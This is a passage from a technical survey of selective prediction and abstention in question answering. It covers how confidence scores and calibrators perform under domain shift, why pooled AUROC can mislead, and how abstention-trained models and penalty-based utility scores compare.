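Lower base accuracy accounts for almost all of the fall in selective accuracy. The classifier also assigned lower confidence to correct answers, which reduced coverage and lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.83.

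Choosing a new threshold on the new answers gives a similar result. Cov@95 fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, and Cov@90 fell from 85.5% to 39.1%. By the odds rule, a 90% target at the new accuracy is about as hard to meet as a 95% target at the old one. If the distributions had stayed fixed, Cov@90 would have been roughly 50%, so lower base accuracy explains about three-quarters of its fall.

Because the model accepted fewer of its answers after the shift, anyone who estimated the new base accuracy from coverage, without labels, would underestimate it. If the acceptance rates had stayed at 76% and 18%, a coverage of 47% would imply that the model got about 50% of the new questions right. It actually got 65% right.

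For some of the other scores that Alves and Vermeersch tested, assuming fixed distributions doesn't even give the right order. Laya, a ready-made model that estimates whether an answer is right, had only 0.2% coverage at the 95% target on familiar questions, so its Cov@90 on the new ones should have been close to zero. It was 10.5%, which moved Laya from sixth to second among eight scores, although its AUROC was the second lowest. Three classifiers trained on the text of the questions and answers should have been well ahead of Laya, but their Cov@90 was between 0.3% and 5.5%. Their most confident answers on the new datasets contained far more errors than the change in base accuracy could produce.

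## Scoring abstention on a mix of familiar and new domains

Alves and Vermeersch scored familiar and new questions separately. On a mixed test set, one threshold applies to both, so confidence scores also have to rank answers from different domains against each other. Kamath and colleagues introduced this setting to question answering, and their tables show where each gain came from.

### Twenty pairs of domains

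They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer SQuAD questions and used five other datasets as new domains: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, NewsQA (with passages from news articles), and TriviaQA and SearchQA (both with passages from web snippets). Each experiment used one of the five as the known domain, from which the developer had 2,000 labelled questions, and another as the unknown domain, which appeared only in the test. Five datasets give 20 such pairs. Each test set combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the unknown domain.

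A developer can add the known-domain questions to the answering model's training data and keep MaxProb as the confidence score, or leave the answering model unchanged and train a calibrator on equal numbers of known-domain and SQuAD questions. The table shows averages over the 20 pairs, with AURC multiplied by 100.

| Answering model trained on | Confidence score | AURC | Cov@80 | Cov@90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
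| SQuAD | MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| SQuAD | Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.67% | 26.68% |
| SQuAD | Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known domain | 18.47 | 56.06% | 29.42% |
| SQuAD | Best possible | 9.64 | 74.92% | 66.59% |
| SQuAD and known domain | MaxProb | 19.61 | 51.75% | 22.76% |
| SQuAD and known domain | Best possible | 8.83 | 76.80% | 68.26% |

The best possible coverage at a target accuracy should equal the base accuracy divided by the target. The SQuAD-trained model answered 80.95% of SQuAD questions correctly, and 48.43%, 44.88%, 42.78%, 40.45% and 17.98% on the other five datasets, an average of 38.90%. With half the questions from SQuAD and half from the other datasets, the base accuracy is 59.93%. Dividing by 0.8 and 0.9 gives 74.91% and 66.59%, which match the table apart from rounding. The oracle area, calculated for each of the five mixtures and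 averaged, also comes to 9.64.

At the 80% accuracy target, MaxProb reached 64% of the highest possible coverage and the calibrator trained on both domains reached 75%. At the 90% target, they reached 32% and 44%.

### Better answers or a better ranking

Adding known-domain questions to the answering model's training lowered AURC by 0.93, from 20.54 to 19.61. It also raised base accuracy from 59.9% to 61.4%, which lowered the best possible AURC by 0.81, so only 0.12 of the drop is left to attribute to better ranking. The calibrator doesn't change the answers, so its entire 2.07 reduction in AURC comes from ranking them better.

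The next table shows the same separation for all the methods. It includes an experiment in which Kamath and colleagues let the developer train on questions from the test domain. They report the AURC for that experiment, and the best possible area, 6.22, can be calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Method | AURC | Best possible | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, MaxProb | 20.54 | 9.64 | 10.90 | 0.36 |
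| Model also trained on known domain, MaxProb | 19.61 | 8.83 | 10.78 | 0.36 |
| Original model, calibrator with known domain | 18.47 | 9.64 | 8.83 | 0.29 |
| Model also trained on test domain, MaxProb | 16.35 | 6.22 | 10.13 | 0.38 |
| Original model, calibrator with test domain | 17.87 | 9.64 | 8.23 | 0.27 |

Even the 0.12 drop is doubtful evidence of a better ranking, because excess AURC depends on base accuracy. With the same rise in accuracy, the excess of a random ordering also falls, from about 30.4 to 29.7. If the retrained model's confidence had removed the same share of that excess as before, the model's own excess would have fallen by about 0.25, twice the actual drop.

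When the test domain is available for training, the order reverses and the retrained model does better, with an AURC of 16.35 against the calibrator's 17.87. Kamath and colleagues note that their preference for the calibrator doesn't hold in this case. The calibrator still ranks its answers better, with an excess AURC of 8.23 against 10.13. The retrained model has the lower AURC because it answers more questions correctly. Its accuracy on the new domain averages 53%, up from 39%, and on SearchQA it rises from 18% to 60%.

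### Why MaxProb does worse on a mixture

When MaxProb was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore withhold some familiar answers that were about 80% likely to be right, while giving some answers from new domains that were probably wrong. This mismatch would do no harm in a test on a single domain, because all the answers being ranked would come from that domain.

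Kamath and colleagues checked this by varying the share of SQuAD questions from none to all in both the calibrator's training data and the test data. The calibrator had a large advantage over MaxProb in AURC only at intermediate shares. With no SQuAD questions or only SQuAD questions, the two methods ranked answers about equally well.

Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, which concerns what to do with questions a system has declined, give figures for a single threshold in many domains. They trained a very small version of BERT on SQuAD and tested it on ten other datasets. With a MaxProb threshold of 0.68, four of the datasets gave these results:

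| Test questions | Coverage | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 47.9% | 15.4% |
| TriviaQA | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| HotpotQA | 49.3% | 58.3% |
| SearchQA | 34.5% | 82.6% |

The model answered about the same share of questions in HotpotQA as in SQuAD, but made almost four times as many errors among the answers it gave. An operator who monitored only coverage would not have noticed the additional errors.

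Some of the difference between domains comes from how answers are marked. SQuAD's test questions each have several accepted answers, although the model saw only one per question in training. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per test question, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD, so an answer with a MaxProb of 0.6 would be right about 60% of the time instead of 80%. MaxProb was still overconfident on the other datasets. If accuracy at that MaxProb stayed near 45% on those datasets, stricter marking on SQuAD would shrink the gap from 35 percentage points to about 15. In *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Kamath (2020) instead suggests that having several accepted answers per question in the other datasets would largely resolve their many near-miss "errors".

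The thesis also shows how much a model's accuracy on a domain depends on which questions are used. Kamath and colleagues kept only the HotpotQA questions that the dataset's creators had classed as hard. Without that filter, the SQuAD-trained model got 60% of HotpotQA's training questions right but only 45% of its validation questions, which are all hard. A calibrator trained on the unfiltered questions would have assigned too much confidence to HotpotQA answers.

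### A score that only names the domain

A confidence score can do well on a mixture without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within a domain. Suppose half the test questions are familiar, with 80% accuracy, and half are new, with 40% accuracy. The score is 1 for every familiar question and 0 for every new one. Two-thirds of all right answers are then familiar, but only a quarter of all wrong ones are. Pairs of one right and one wrong answer divide as follows:

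| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | New domain | 1/2 | 1 |
| Familiar domain | Familiar domain | 1/6 | 0.5 (tie) |
| New domain | New domain | 1/4 | 0.5 (tie) |
| New domain | Familiar domain | 1/12 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/8 = 17/24, or 0.71, although AUROC is 0.50 within each domain.

Seven-twelfths of the pairs compare answers from different domains. If a better score raised AUROC within the new domain from 0.5 to 0.7 and changed nothing else, the pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.05. A score can also rank answers perfectly within each domain and still have a pooled AUROC of 0.50, as in the earlier example.

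The mixing ratio also changes the result. The score that only identifies the domain has a pooled AUROC of 0.57 when 10% of the questions are familiar, 0.60 when 90% are, and 0.50 when the test contains only one domain. Two studies that mix the same datasets in different proportions can therefore report different AUROCs for the same score.

Zhang, Gong and Choi give a reason to expect calibrators to pick up this kind of signal. They gave their calibrator the answering model's internal representation of each question and passage. When they plotted these representations for SQuAD and HotpotQA, a straight line almost separated the two datasets, but right and wrong answers were much harder to separate. They also measured an AUROC of 0.715 for MaxProb on a pool of SQuAD and Natural Questions. A score based only on which dataset a question came from would get about 0.70, given the accuracies that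 Kamath and colleagues measured on those two datasets. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a pooled AUROC of 0.715 could be consistent with very different abilities to separate right from wrong answers within each dataset.

Pooling can change a ranking even when the groups aren't domains. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which compares ways of detecting false statements by language models, divided each dataset into folds, the parts used in turn for testing. On one dataset, the Gated Hybrid method had the highest average AUROC across folds, 0.731. Pooling the same scores across folds lowered its AUROC to 0.688 and put another method first, with 0.728. The dataset has only 30 questions, so neither lead means much.

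Knowing whether a question comes from a familiar or a new domain helps a user who sets one threshold, because answering familiar questions first avoids many errors. It doesn't help the user choose which of the new questions to answer.

### Where the measures disagree

A confidence score based only on a question's domain would also give mixed results on the three measures in the Kamath study. A system that answered all the SQuAD questions and nothing else would have 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. Its Cov@80 would be at least 50%, better than MaxProb's 48.23%, but only because SQuAD accuracy is just above the 80% target. Its Cov@90 would be zero, because its score is the same for every SQuAD question and can't pick out a more accurate subset. Its AURC would be 25.5, worse than MaxProb's 20.54.

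A similar disagreement appears between two scores that Kamath and colleagues tested. One came from a version of their calibrator that used only the lengths of the passage and the answer, without any of the model's probabilities. The other was the variance in the answer's probability across 30 runs of the model with random parts switched off (dropout), with low variance counting as high confidence. The table also includes MaxProb and their outlier detector, which estimates whether a question comes from SQuAD.

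| Confidence score | AURC | Cov@80 | Cov@90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| Outlier detector | 24.23 | 37.91% | 14.26% |
| Calibrator using lengths only | 26.41 | 24.57% | 0.08% |
| Negative dropout variance | 28.13 | 24.50% | 15.40% |

The calibrator that uses only lengths has a better AURC than dropout variance. Their Cov@80 is nearly the same, differing by about six questions in 8,000. Dropout variance is far ahead on Cov@90, answering about 1,230 questions while the calibrator answers six.

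Lengths partly indicate which dataset a question comes from, and the datasets differ in accuracy, so the calibrator can rank many likely errors low. But it can rarely find a group of answers that is 90% accurate, since the model gets only 81% right even on SQuAD. Dropout variance does find such a group, but it ranks many of the remaining answers badly. One likely reason is that a probability that stays near zero in every run also has low variance, so some very poor answers look trustworthy.

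Removing passage length from the full calibrator also hurt it, raising AURC from 18.47 to 19.79 and erasing nearly two-thirds of its advantage over MaxProb. Kamath and colleagues point out that passage length differs greatly between domains and that longer passages give the model more ways to answer wrongly. The calibrator's advantage may therefore come partly from recognizing the domain and partly from recognizing hard questions within it, and a pooled score can't separate the two.

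### Figures for each domain

Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by reporting base accuracy and a ranking measure for each domain, along with each domain's coverage and accuracy at the shared threshold. Kamath and colleagues report part of this in an appendix, giving the accuracy of the answers in each domain and the share of all answers that came from it. The last column shows the coverage within each domain, which is that share multiplied by total coverage and divided by one half. These values are approximate because they combine averages over the 20 pairs.

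| Target | Confidence score | Domain | Share of answers given | Accuracy of those answers | Coverage within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | MaxProb | SQuAD | 61.6% | 92.5% | 59% |
| 80% | MaxProb | New | 38.4% | 58.0% | 37% |
| 80% | Calibrator | SQuAD | 67.6% | 89.1% | 76% |
| 80% | Calibrator | New | 32.4% | 59.6% | 36% |
| 90% | MaxProb | SQuAD | 67.9% | 97.4% | 29% |
| 90% | MaxProb | New | 32.2% | 71.2% | 14% |
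| 90% | Calibrator | SQuAD | 78.7% | 94.4% | 46% |
| 90% | Calibrator | New | 21.3% | 72.3% | 13% |

All of the calibrator's extra coverage comes from SQuAD. At the 80% accuracy target, it answers 76% of the SQuAD questions, up from 59%, but slightly fewer of the questions from new domains, and its answers to those are only 1.6 points more accurate. The method improves abstention under domain shift mainly by answering more familiar questions. This helps people who ask such questions, but the system is about as useful as before to someone who asks only about new domains.

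The same person would also get far less than the advertised accuracy, since only 58% to 60% of the new answers are right at an overall target of 80%. Most of this shortfall comes from low base accuracy on the new domains and would remain even if confidence worked equally well in both domains. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, propose a reference for judging such gaps. It gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but picks them at random from all the right and all the wrong ones, regardless of group. On the Kamath results at the 80% target, this reference would be about 62% accurate on the new domains, so uneven confidence accounts for only a few points of the shortfall.

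Jones and colleagues found that real systems usually did worse than the reference for the least accurate group. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, lowering overall coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more, although average accuracy improved. Their groups are combinations of a label and a misleading feature, not domains, but a pooled curve hides accuracy gaps between groups and between domains in the same way.

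Readers can also use figures for each domain to calculate results for other mixtures. The next table uses the thresholds that gave roughly 80% accuracy on the half-and-half test and varies only the share of SQuAD questions.

| Share of SQuAD questions | MaxProb coverage | MaxProb accuracy | Calibrator coverage | Calibrator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| 50% | 48% | 79% | 56% | 80% |
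| 10% | 39% | 63% | 40% | 65% |

So the choice of a half-and-half mixture matters a great deal. When 90% of the questions come from SQuAD, the calibrator answers 15 percentage points more of them than MaxProb does, with slightly lower accuracy, but when only 10% do, the two methods' results are nearly the same. Kamath and colleagues retrained the calibrator for each ratio they tried, so their results at these ratios would differ somewhat.

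Many studies pool all their questions, so the largest dataset dominates the result. Alves and Vermeersch validated their scores on 10,705 answers, of which only 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On the whole pool, their classifier ranked answers best, and a language model asked to grade the answers was near the bottom. On TruthfulQA alone, the language model had an AUROC of 0.66 and the classifier 0.62. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so neither the pooled result nor the separate one shows which method is better on TruthfulQA.

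### Later comparisons with MaxProb

Later work has given a less favourable picture of methods meant to replace MaxProb. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared several methods on 17 datasets, which covered question answering, inference between sentences and the detection of duplicate questions. No method beat MaxProb consistently and by a considerable margin. Their question answering results, again for BERT trained on SQuAD and with AURC multiplied by 100, were:

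| Test questions | MaxProb | Calibrator | Average over dropout runs | Calibrator that reads the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 6.71 | 6.15 | 6.00 | 14.72 |
| New datasets, average | 46.73 | 45.93 | 44.35 | 60.31 |
| Adversarial questions | 33.69 | 33.27 | 33.05 | 47.87 |

The calibrator that used a few simple features was slightly better than MaxProb on every line. The one that used the full text was much worse, perhaps because the text alone is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. Dropout did best here, but it requires running the model many times per question, and it made the ranking worse on adversarial tests of the other two tasks.

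These results are consistent with those of Kamath and colleagues. Varshney and colleagues scored each new dataset without SQuAD questions in the test and trained their calibrators only on data from the training domain. Kamath and colleagues also found almost no advantage on unmixed tests. Together, the two studies suggest that a calibrator helps mostly by putting answers from different domains on a common scale.

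In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tested both settings with RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT. Their new domains were TriviaQA, HotpotQA and an adversarial version of SQuAD in which each passage ends with a misleading sentence. The table shows results for a calibrator like that of Kamath and colleagues when its known domain differed from the test domain. Scores are the area under a curve of answer quality against coverage, with partial credit for overlapping answers, and higher is better.

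| Known domain | Test domain | Mixed with SQuAD: MaxProb | Mixed with SQuAD: calibrator | New domain only: MaxProb | New domain only: calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 89.5 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| TriviaQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 85.6 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
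| HotpotQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 85.0 | 86.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

The calibrator beat MaxProb in all six cases on the mixtures, but in only two on the new domain alone. The test setting isn't the only difference between these results, because the calibrators for the mixtures were also trained on SQuAD questions. Still, reporting only the mixtures would have made the method look much better than reporting only the new domains.

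Labels from the test domain didn't always help this calibrator either. With 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, it scored 76.6 on the rest of TriviaQA, about the same as MaxProb's 76.7, and with 100 it scored 74.8. Ye and Durrett then added features that estimate how much each kind of word influenced the answer. With 500 labels, this version beat MaxProb on every new domain, by 2.0 points on TriviaQA, 2.5 on HotpotQA and 13.0 on adversarial SQuAD. These gains within a new domain required labels from that domain and many extra runs of the model for each question.

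Zhang, Gong and Choi tested calibrators on four new datasets. A calibrator using Kamath and colleagues' features plus dropout reached an AUROC of 0.692 and a Cov@80 of 51.5%, compared with 0.667 and 45.9% for MaxProb. The test contained no SQuAD questions, but it pooled four datasets on which accuracy probably differed widely, so part of this gain could again come from telling the datasets apart.

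Newer language models show a similar dependence on the training domain. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before it answers, and compares this method with classifiers that read a model's internal state and with separate models trained to predict success. The classifiers and separate models could improve calibration on familiar tasks, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to new programming and factual questions.

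## Comparing systems that answer with different accuracy

Developers also have to choose between models, or between versions of one model before and after further training, where both the answers and the confidence scores differ. Kamath and colleagues' retrained model, for example, had a lower AURC mostly because it answered more questions correctly. When base accuracy differs, systems can rank differently on two measures even with the same test questions.

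### Two systems on Natural Questions

Zhang, Gong and Choi tested two systems on Natural Questions without supplying a passage. The extractive system retrieves 100 passages and selects its answer from one of them. The generative system, a small version of the language model T5, receives only the question and writes an answer from what it learned in training. Each system had a calibrator that used the system's scores and its internal representation of the input. The last two rows of the table follow from base accuracy and AUROC.

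| | Generative (T5) | Extractive |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 25.5% | 41.0% |
| AUROC | 0.929 | 0.787 |
| Cov@80 | 11.3% | 30.5% |
| Ceiling on Cov@80 | 31.9% | 51.3% |
| AUGRC by formula | 0.29 | 0.23 |

T5's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones far better than the extractive system's does. The extractive system is still the better choice when 80% of answers must be right, because it can answer nearly three times as many questions at that accuracy. It also has a better AUGRC, which means it is less likely to give a wrong answer when the question and the answering rate are both chosen at random.

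No improvement to T5's confidence score could give it a better AUGRC than the extractive system. Even if its answers were ranked perfectly, T5 would get 0.28, which is worse than the 0.26 the extractive system gets with the poorest of the three confidence scores that Zhang, Gong and Choi tried on it. T5's actual AUGRC of 0.291 is barely better than the 0.295 the extractive system would get with its answers in random order.

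T5's lower ceiling explains only part of the gap in Cov@80, since T5 reaches 35% of its ceiling and the extractive system reaches 60%. When it answers every question, T5 gives about three wrong answers for every right one. To be 80% accurate, it must keep a share of its right answers that is 11.7 times the share of wrong answers it keeps. The extractive system needs a ratio of only 5.8. At its 80% threshold, T5 withholds 97% of its wrong answers, compared with 90% for the extractive system, but it also withholds 65% of its right ones.

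A small model answering from memory probably makes many guesses that have little chance of being right, which would make its errors easy to spot and raise its AUROC. Two systems can then differ greatly in AUROC but little in coverage. With simpler confidence scores, T5 had an AUROC of 0.866 and the extractive system 0.652, yet both had a Cov@80 of 10.4%. Zhang, Gong and Choi conclude that calibration is hard to compare across models of different accuracy.

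### The same answers in familiar and new domains

AUROC and Cov@80 agree much better when every method scores the same answers. The table gives fuller results from Zhang, Gong and Choi's reading tests. In these tests, calibrators trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions scored one model's answers to questions from those datasets and from four new ones.

| Confidence score | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | Cov@80, familiar | Cov@80, new |
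|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.715 | 0.667 | 49.2% | 45.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues' features, with dropout | 0.755 | 0.692 | 53.4% | 51.5% |
| Representation of question and passage | 0.763 | 0.694 | 57.8% | 54.3% |
| Representation and features | 0.770 | 0.704 | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| The same, plus a paraphrased question | 0.787 | 0.714 | 59.3% | 55.9% |
| The same, plus a paraphrased passage | 0.794 | 0.721 | 60.7% | 57.6% |

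AUROC and Cov@80 both fall for every method in the new domains, and they rank the methods almost identically. Zhang, Gong and Choi ran eight such tests, some with adversarial or unanswerable questions, and the two measures agree on the better method in 96 of 100 pairs. All four disagreements involve the calibrator with a paraphrased question, and coverage differs by less than one percentage point in each.

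An appendix to the paper gives different coverage for the calibrator that uses only the representation (62.8% and 59.3%) but the same AUROCs. If the appendix is right, this calibrator has the best coverage in both columns, and the measures agree on 90 pairs instead of 96.

The best calibrator's lead over MaxProb in AUROC is about a third smaller on new questions than on familiar ones, but its lead in Cov@80 is nearly the same, at 11.7 points on new questions and 11.5 on familiar ones.

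These coverages aren't comparable with those of Kamath and colleagues. A Cov@80 of 57.6% requires a base accuracy of at least 46%, whereas their model would average less than 39% on the same four datasets. The models or the question samples must therefore have differed substantially.

### Models trained to abstain

All these systems have a threshold that an evaluator can move. A language model trained to abstain has no such threshold, so it yields a single risk-coverage point instead of a curve, and evaluators can't compute its AURC or Cov@t.

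Retraining a model with different rewards for abstaining doesn't reliably produce a risk-coverage curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for abstaining. They trained versions with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three models and three datasets. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine model-dataset pairs, and a higher reward for abstaining didn't always reduce it. Adding an external threshold to a trained model can only lower its coverage.

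Studies of such models usually report a single score. The first section described two models, one that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Any single score that compares them over all questions has to give abstentions a value, which the last column shows on a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right one is worth 1.

| Score | Answers 5% | Answers 80% | Value of abstaining |
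|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% | 0 |
| Right minus wrong | 4.9% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers over all questions) | 0.05% | 8% | 1 |

An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy and as a right answer in the hallucination rate. Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right answers gives an abstention a score of 0, halfway between a right answer (+1) and a wrong one (-1).

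For every 100 questions, the other model gives 75 more answers than the cautious model and gets 67.05 more right, a rate of 89.4%. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, the cautious model is the better choice only if an abstention is worth more than 0.894.

The valuation also lets a model improve its score without making better decisions. If the second model withheld half of its answers at random, its hallucination rate would fall from 8% to 4%. Right minus wrong has the same weakness when accuracy is below 50%, because the average answer then loses points. A model that answers every question and gets 40% right scores −20, but it would score −10 if it abstained on a random half of the questions. A model that abstains more in a new domain can therefore seem to cope well with the shift even if it abstains at random.

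Selective accuracy needs no such value, but it would favour the model that answers 5%.

### Risk at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues compare systems at the same number of abstentions, so they don't need to assign abstentions a value. They count the answers the trained model gives, k, and take the k most confident answers from a system with a threshold. They then compare the two error rates, which are the systems' risks at matched coverage.

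Matching coverage requires confidence scores but no correctness labels, so an evaluator could also do it in a new domain. The result applies only at the trained model's coverage. If that model answers 70% of familiar questions and 40% of new ones, the other system is compared with it at 70% coverage on the familiar questions and 40% on the new ones.

A lower error rate at matched coverage can come from better answers or from better choices about which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these by comparing each response with the answer the starting model would have given. They define two quantities:

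- answering ability = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) / questions answered;
- distinguishing ability = the share of abstentions on which the starting model would have been wrong.

If c is coverage and a is the starting model's base accuracy, then:

risk = (1 − a)/c − answering ability − [(1 − c)/c] × distinguishing ability.

Suppose the starting model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. After training, the model answers 600 questions and abstains on 400, including 320 that the starting model got wrong. The other 80 original errors are among the questions it answers. Training corrects 40 of these but makes 10 previously right answers wrong, which leaves 50 errors in 600 answers, a risk of 8.3%.

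Answering ability is 30/600, or 5 percentage points, and distinguishing ability is 320/400, or 80%. The formula gives a risk of 66.7% − 5% − 53.3% = 8.3%. A threshold that withheld 320 of the starting model's wrong answers would leave 80 errors, a risk of 13.3%. The 5-point difference in risk comes entirely from better answers.

### Where the advantage of abstention training comes from

Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared TruthRL with thresholds on three confidence scores from the starting model. The first is the average probability of the words in the answer. The second, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when prompted to evaluate its own answer. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning.

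The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions. The published figures imply a base accuracy of 60.2%. Putting this value into the formula gives the error rates for word probability, P(True) and random withholding.

| Method | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 6.1 points | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |
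| P(True) | 0 | 75.4% | 26.4% |
| Word probability | 0 | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Random withholding | 0 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

TruthRL's error rate is 22 points lower than that of a system that uses word probability to decide when to abstain, and about 16 of those points come from better abstention. Compared with a system that uses semantic entropy, its error rate is 6 points lower, and all of that difference comes from better answers. An evaluator who used only word probability, the weaker confidence score, would have concluded that abstention training mainly teaches a model when to abstain.

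Averaged over all nine cases, distinguishing ability was 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for word probability. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every case and averaged 5.1 points. Most of its advantage over a good confidence score such as semantic entropy therefore came from answering better.

Marking errors could distort this result if the judge wrongly rejected right answers more often for some versions of a model than for others. The human check described earlier showed no sign of this. Among 100 outputs from each stage, the judge wrongly rejected 8 right answers before training, 9 after training for accuracy and 8 after TruthRL.

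Distinguishing ability is comparable only between methods applied to the same model and questions at the same coverage. For Qwen2.5-7B, word probability had a distinguishing ability of 78.9% on PopQA and 43.8% on TriviaQA, yet it did slightly worse than chance on PopQA and slightly better than chance on TriviaQA. The figures imply that the model got about 80.4% of PopQA questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would have scored 80.4% there. A rise in distinguishing ability after a domain shift could likewise reflect only a drop in the model's accuracy.

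### Training for accuracy first

If better answers explain the advantage, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and leave abstention to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that accuracy training raised base accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in the nine cases. The training affected AUROC unevenly and often made Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence signals much worse at ranking answers.

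They also tested a fourth confidence score, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, which they refitted after training. Across the four scores and nine cases, AURC fell in 28 of 36 combinations, often while AUROC fell as well. Someone comparing AUROCs would have rejected many changes that improved the system as a whole.

The AUGRC formula shows how large a drop in AUROC a gain in accuracy can offset. At 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80, AUGRC is 0.128. If accuracy rises to 64%, AUROC can fall to about 0.73 before AUGRC gets worse. There is no fixed trade-off between accuracy and AUROC for AURC, because AURC depends on where in the ranking the errors are.

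At matched coverage, accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points. The accuracy-trained models with the small classifier beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Their lead was larger over R-Tuning (8.1 points), which teaches a model to add whether it is sure or unsure, and UCPO (9.4 points), which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Both also had higher average error rates than a threshold on the untrained model's semantic entropy, so training a model to abstain wasn't an advantage in itself.

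Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so their results don't show what happens under domain shift. In a new domain, training might introduce as many errors as it corrects, and the classifier might be worse at ranking answers.

### Putting a price on errors

Many evaluators do want one number that counts both coverage and mistakes, and they can get it by stating the value of an abstention openly. Let t be that value on the scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Terven and colleagues subtract t from every outcome, so a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns nothing. The average per question is then:

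utility = coverage × (selective accuracy − t).

The penalty scores described earlier instead add 1 point for a right answer and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Both scales rank systems in the same order at a given t, and a system that always abstains scores zero on either.

Cov@80 applies its 80% threshold to the average accuracy of the answers given, so confident answers can make up for doubtful ones. Utility with t = 0.8 applies the threshold to each answer, so giving an answer raises expected utility only if that answer is more than 80% likely to be right. In the ten-answer example, Cov@80 is 60%, and giving those six answers has a utility of 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.8) = 0.02. Giving only the top two, both right, has a utility of 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04.

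Utility depends on selective accuracy, so it can turn negative in a new domain even if the confidence score ranks answers as well as before. In the invented example where score A's AUROC stays at 0.80, if the system gives only high-confidence answers and t = 0.75, utility falls from 0.13 at 80% base accuracy to 0.06 at 60% and −0.01 at 40%.

Terven and colleagues found a real case of this. The table shows utility averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 for their original filter and their trained judge, both calibrated on TriviaQA.

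| | AUROC, TriviaQA | Utility, TriviaQA | AUROC, NQ-Open | Utility, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 0.779 | 0.024 | 0.648 | −0.031 |
| Trained judge | 0.852 | 0.042 | 0.787 | −0.012 |

The judge ranked answers on NQ-Open about as well as the filter did on TriviaQA, but the judge's utility was negative and the filter's was positive. At the 0.85 threshold on NQ-Open, the filter had the better utility, −0.002 against the judge's −0.008, but only because it gave a single answer. After Terven and colleagues corrected some of the marks by hand, the judge's average utility on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, with an uncertainty range that included zero, so the test doesn't establish that users would be better off without the judge's answers.

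### Telling the model the price

An evaluator can apply a penalty for wrong answers only when scoring, or also state it in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests commercial systems that answer from a set of documents, deducts 4 points for each wrong answer without stating the penalty in the prompt. Its score therefore reflects how often each product abstains by default.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue for telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can't adjust to a scoring rule it doesn't know, and scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. They asked four models 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows each model's accuracy with no rule stated, then its score as right answers minus wrong answers, first without the rule stated and then with it.

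| Model | Accuracy | Right minus wrong, unstated | Right minus wrong, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
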